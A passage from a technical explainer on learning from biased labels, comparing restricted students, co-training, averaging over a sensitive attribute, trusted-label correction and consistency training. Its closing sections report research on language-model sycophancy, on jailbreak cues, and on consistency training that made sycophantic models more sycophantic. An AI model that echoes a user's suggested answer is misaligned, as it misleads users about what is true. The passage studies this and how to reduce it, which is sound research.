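2. Use its probabilities as labels for many unlabelled cases, and train a second model to predict these labels from W alone.
3. Correct the second model's answers for the errors in those labels.
4. Combine the two models' answers by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the overall share of positive cases.

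The second model must not build on the first one's answers while it trains. The first model already predicts its own labels perfectly, so the second would learn to add nothing.

For the third step, suppose that we turn each probability into a yes-or-no label by a random draw. Let ε₁ be the chance that a correct report gets the label "correct", and ε₀ the chance that an incorrect report gets the label "incorrect". Then

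Pr(Y = 1 ∣ W) = (average label given W + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

The developer can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ from the first classifier's own probabilities, without any true labels.

For example, suppose half of all reports are correct, and the text looks strong in 80% of the correct reports and 20% of the incorrect ones. Well-known authors wrote 60% of the correct reports and 40% of the incorrect ones. The first classifier gives strong texts an 80% probability of being correct and weak texts 20%, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.68. Its average probability is 53.6% for reports by well-known authors and 46.4% for reports by unknown ones. The correction turns these into 60% and 40%, the true shares of correct reports in each group. The combined student then gives a probability of 86% for a strong text by a well-known author and 73% for a strong text by an unknown one.

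The paper proves that, given enough unlabelled data, this procedure finds the best possible full-view answers if X carries some information about the truth and X and W are independent given the truth. In the example, independence means that among correct reports, texts by well-known and unknown authors are equally likely to look strong, and the same holds among incorrect reports. The labels are then equally reliable for both kinds of author, so one correction works for both. The first classifier can be barely better than chance, but a weaker one needs more unlabelled cases.

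In a synthetic test, X matched the correct label 75% of the time in every setting. W matched it 95% or 70% of the time, depending on the training setting, but only 10% of the time in the test setting. A model trained the ordinary way relied on W and scored 9.9%. The classifier using X alone scored 74.7%, and the full algorithm scored 89.2%, close to the best possible score of 90%. The gains were smaller, 2 to 3 percentage points, on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about the same.

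The classifier on X learned from correct labels in these experiments, but the institute would have to train it on the reviewers' marks. Even unbiased errors in those marks distort the result. If the reviewers mark one report in five wrongly at random, the restricted student gives 68% for strong texts and 32% for weak ones. The third step then estimates that well-known authors are right 67% of the time instead of 60%. The paper describes the need for a stable and calibrated first classifier as perhaps the greatest obstacle to using the method in practice.

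The independence condition can also easily fail. Suppose that in one case a sound text is correct only if its author is well known, and in another only if its author is unknown. If the two kinds of author are equally common and write equally sound texts, both cases have the same unlabelled data and the same best restricted student, so no method that relies on these alone can learn how to use the author's name.

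A more likely problem is that the text reveals who wrote it. In the earlier example, the restricted student answers 80% for polished reports and 50% for rough ones, mostly because of who writes them. Its average answer is 74% for well-known authors and 56% for unknown ones. The correction stretches these averages to 156% and −26%, which the algorithm cuts off at 100% and 0%. The second model ends up certain that well-known authors are always right, a worse prejudice than the reviewers had. The developer can at least tell from the impossible values that something is wrong. The algorithm did well on one synthetic dataset that broke the independence condition, scoring 88.6% against 74.9% for X alone, but the paper doesn't identify a weaker condition that would explain this.

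Khani and Liang repair a restricted student by training it on the original labels plus labels that a full-view model assigns to unlabelled examples. In their linear setting, where the visible features determine the withheld one, the repaired student makes exactly the same predictions as the full-view model without needing the withheld feature. Their experiments also tested resistance to tampering by counting an answer as correct only if it stayed right for every possible value of that feature. On this test, the full-view model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 47.3% on the digit pairs and from 83.5% to 66.7% on the photographs. The repaired student, which never reads the feature, stayed at 92.7% and 83.2%.

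The repair helps when labels are correct but scarce, but it does not correct a supervisor's bias. A full-view model trained on the reviewers' marks would label new reports as the reviewers do, so the repaired student would give the same answers as an ordinary restricted student.

### Two incomplete views that label for each other

A developer can instead have two models teach each other, a method Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998 as *co-training*. One classifier sees one part of each input, such as the words on a web page, and the other sees a different part, such as the text of links to that page. Both start from a small set of correct labels, and each then labels new examples for the other. Early theory assumed that either view alone was enough to get every answer right, but an author's name plainly is not.

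Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, drop this assumption. They define the *insufficiency* of a view as

1 − E[ |2p − 1| ],

where p is the probability that the answer is "correct" given that view. It is 0 if the view always settles the question and 1 if the view says nothing. They prove that it equals twice the lowest error rate that the view allows. In the bell-curve example from the last section, the text allows 84.1% accuracy and the reputation score 69.1%, so their insufficiencies are about 0.32 and 0.62.

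In their algorithm, each classifier gives a number between −1 and +1. The sign is its answer, and the size, called the margin, is its confidence. When either classifier's margin on an unlabelled example passes a threshold, that classifier's answer becomes the example's label, and both classifiers train on the enlarged set. This repeats until no new example qualifies. A second version lowers the thresholds as the classifiers improve.

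The guarantees depend on how much confidence is worth. Wang and Zhou first assume that a classifier whose error rate is close to the best possible for its view also gives margins close to the best classifier's. If every example then gets a confident label from at least one view, each classifier's error is at most about

½ (η₁ + η₂ + d),

where η₁ and η₂ are the lowest error rates of the two views and d is how often their best classifiers disagree. For the bell-curve example this comes to 42%, a weak promise for a text classifier that could get down to 16%. They get a much better bound by also assuming that the best classifier for a view is always right when that view is informative enough. Each classifier then comes close to the lowest error rate its own view allows.

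Even that better bound only brings the text classifier up to the level of an ideal restricted student, which lacks the extra 2.7 points of accuracy that come from using the text and the reputation together. The assumptions are also very demanding. If every report gets a confident label and every confident label is right, the institute has correct labels for its whole collection and could train a full-view student on them. In the bell-curve example, no score is conclusive, and many reports have a middling text and a middling reputation, so neither classifier would label them.

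The method also needs to start with correct labels. If the institute started with the reviewers' marks, the classifier that sees names would give well-known authors' reports a margin of 0.8, when it should be only 0.3. Its labels for those reports would pass the threshold because the reviewers exaggerate.

### Training with the name and averaging over it

The full-view student learns how the marks depend on the name, and the developer can then average the name's effect away by marginalization, as the admissions team did with gender. The student answers each report once for each kind of author, and the developer weights these answers by how common each kind is in the whole collection. This differs from leaving the name out in one detail:

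restricted student: g(x) = Σ f(x, w) · Pr(w ∣ x)

averaged student: h(x) = Σ f(x, w) · Pr(w)

where f(x, w) is the reviewers' average mark for a text x by an author of kind w. The restricted student weights each kind of author by how likely that kind is to have written this particular text, so a polished style raises its answer by suggesting a famous author. The averaged student uses the same weights for every text, which stops the style from standing in for the name. The table shows the result for the example with polished and rough reports.

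| | Polished reports | Rough reports | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are correct | 63% | 57% | |
| Full-view student | 90% or 40%, by author | 90% or 40%, by author | 0.0425 |
| Restricted student | 80% | 50% | 0.0185 |
| Averaged student | 65% | 65% | 0.0050 |

The averaged student has the same error as the restricted student did when the text gave no hint of the author, because averaging discards everything the name indicates, valid or not, including the 6 points by which polished reports really are better. On the field studies from the last section, averaging would lose as much as hiding the name does.

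Economists and actuaries developed this method for cases where the law or public opinion forbids using an attribute such as race or gender. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models that set prices or decide eligibility. Their method removes proxy effects, and they report that it keeps more predictive accuracy than banning every contentious variable, such as postcodes. In insurance, *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) distinguishes the price that uses the attribute, the price that omits it and the averaged price. The last two are equal if the attribute doesn't change the expected loss once the other features are known.

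The weights don't have to match the collection. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer may choose other weights, for example to make prices correct on average. If the institute used weights of 40% and 60% instead of 50% each, the averaged student would answer 60% for every report, which would also remove the remaining bias. But the institute would have to know that 60% of the reports are correct to choose those weights.

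Developers can also compare the two models to check whether a feature is acting as a proxy for the missing attribute. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats the problem as omitted-variable bias, in which a feature's estimated effect absorbs the effect of a missing one. If the estimate shifts when the missing attribute goes back into the model, the feature was acting as a proxy. In the reviewing example, the effect of polish drops from 30 points to zero when the name is added. This check needs only the reviewers' marks.

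Averaging fails when the student must predict outcomes for combinations that hardly appear in its training data. If well-known authors never write rough reports, its prediction for a rough report by a well-known author is a guess. Averaging also does harm when the attribute makes up for something missing from X, as it did for the women in the admissions study.

*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that looks similar but has a different purpose. A network sees information about the labeller during training, such as identity or experience, and a second output learns to predict without that information, using the same internal features. In one synthetic test, where a careless labeller gave random answers 30% of the time, a classifier built on these features agreed with the ideal one 96.7% of the time, against 91.0% when the network had never seen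 who the labeller was. The second output approximates the average weighted by Pr(w ∣ x), so it is trained toward the same answers as a restricted student but needs less data to reach them. In the table, it would end up at 80% and 50%.

### Correcting the restricted student with trusted labels

None of these methods measures what the name is worth, and a small set of trusted labels can. The institute keeps the restricted student, which learned from many marks, and uses the trusted labels to fit only the part that is missing:

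answer = g(X) + a + b · (f − g).

Here a corrects the average remaining bias, and b · (f − g) estimates t, how much the truth changes with the author. The institute already has a and b from the line it fitted to decide whether to hide the name. With a at 0, setting b to 0 gives the restricted student and setting b to 1 gives the full-view student, so hiding and showing the name are two points on a scale.

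In the running example, f − g is +25 points for well-known authors and −25 for unknown ones. With enough trusted labels, the institute finds a = −5 points and b = 0.2. The corrected student gives 65 − 5 + 5 = 65% for well-known authors and 65 − 5 − 5 = 55% for unknown ones. These match the ideal student's answers exactly.

The errors in the fitted values of a and b matter when there are few trusted labels. With n trusted labels, each adds about 0.2375/n to the squared error, so the corrected student's excess error is about 0.475/n.

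| Trusted labels | Excess squared error of the corrected student |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0095 |
| 95 | 0.0050, the same as the restricted student |
| 170 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 |

The correction therefore becomes worthwhile after about 95 labels. An institute that wants to be sure the name is informative would need about 380, the number at which the 10-point gap between the two kinds of author is two standard errors from zero.

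The term f − g is especially useful when W takes many values. An institute can't check enough reports by each of 5,000 authors, but the marks already show which authors the reviewers favour, so it only needs trusted labels to estimate how much weight that favour deserves. The term can't help with evidence that the reviewers ignored. If they never read the line about the second laboratory, f doesn't depend on it, and the institute has to fit a separate term for that line. Estimating that term would take few trusted labels, because the finding moves the truth by 30 points either way.

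*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes a closely related method for developers who have labels from the new setting. They freeze the classifier that uses X and refit only the one that uses W, so that their combined predictions match the labels. The paper also cites evidence that refitting only the last layer of an ordinary network outperforms more elaborate training on benchmarks with misleading features.

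Using a single correction for all reports assumes that the author's name is about equally informative in all of them. Suppose one report in ten is a field study, where the truth is 30 points higher or lower depending on the author, and in the other reports the difference is only 5 points either way. A single fitted correction would be 7.5 points, which is slightly too large for ordinary reports and far too small for field studies. It would still halve the information loss, from 0.01125 to about 0.0056. If the trusted labels leave out field studies, the correction will be 5 points, and nothing in the data will show that this is wrong for them.

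In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use questions with known answers from other datasets to train a strong model to predict whether it knows an answer. When it probably does, it trains on its own answer instead of the weak supervisor's label. With a very weak supervisor, this raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% with plain training to 83.3%, and the gains on two other tasks were about 3 points. The method decides when to ignore the supervisor, but it doesn't show the student how to read the withheld evidence. If a report's text doesn't settle the question, the student would still learn from the reviewers' marks, including their bias.

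### Training language models to ignore a visible cue

Developers of language models often can't delete the misleading evidence, because it is in the user's message. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" makes many models more likely to answer B, a tendency called sycophancy. *Consistency training* leaves such cues in the prompt and trains the model to answer as if they were absent.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two forms of consistency training. In one, the model answers a question without the cue and is then trained to give the same answer with the cue. In the other, it is trained to make its internal activations on the prompt with the cue resemble those on the prompt without it. Both reduced sycophancy about equally in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. But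 because the training target is the model's own answer without the cue, if training succeeds completely, the model behaves like a restricted student and loses the cue's valid information too.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured that loss. They trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training and looked at questions the models got wrong without a cue. Before training, the models followed a cue on more than half of these questions, whether it named the correct answer or another wrong one. After training, they followed both kinds far less, and by about the same amount. Gupta and colleagues had decided to call a method selective if correct cues lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. In nearly every case, correct cues lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones.

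They also tried to make one method selective by changing its targets. One variant shifted the targets toward the cue, as if the cue were right with a fixed probability. Another used the correct answers to decide which targets to keep. Both mostly weakened the training, so the models followed cues more, whether the cues were correct or wrong.

The test was hard to pass, though. The cues in the training data named a wrong answer 80% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing on a four-option question, and nothing in the wording showed which cues were reliable. Ignoring such cues is close to the right policy. But if a name is right more often than chance, a model could learn its value from training that rewards correct answers. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues that did this using reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time, and the models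 kept their performance when the cue was right. That training needs the correct answer to every question, which an institute with a few hundred trusted labels doesn't have.

Training a model to ignore something is also less reliable than deleting it. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. Resetting the few attention heads that carry cues to the answer corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, so the mechanism for following cues was still there. The training target can also be bad from the start. Gupta and colleagues report that, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by Africa and Mani, consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

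### What each method requires of the evidence

The methods differ most in what the developer must know about W and in whether the student still reads it after the student is deployed.

| Method | What has to be true of W | Trusted labels | Reads W in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted student teaches a second model | Independent of the text, given the truth | None in theory, but some to calibrate the restricted student | Yes |
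| Two views label for each other | Together with the text, settles almost every case | A starting set | Only the classifier for that view |
| Averaging over W | Adds little about the truth, and occurs with every kind of text | None | No |
| Correction with trusted labels | Has a similar effect on most reports | About 100 or more in the running example | Yes |
| Consistency training | Carries little information, and looks and sits as it did in training | None | Still visible, and sometimes followed |

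The last column matters if the institute trains a writing model against its student. A corrected student would still give 10 points for fame after the writing model had made names meaningless, while an averaged student would give none. The corrected student is safer for evidence that the writing model can't fake.
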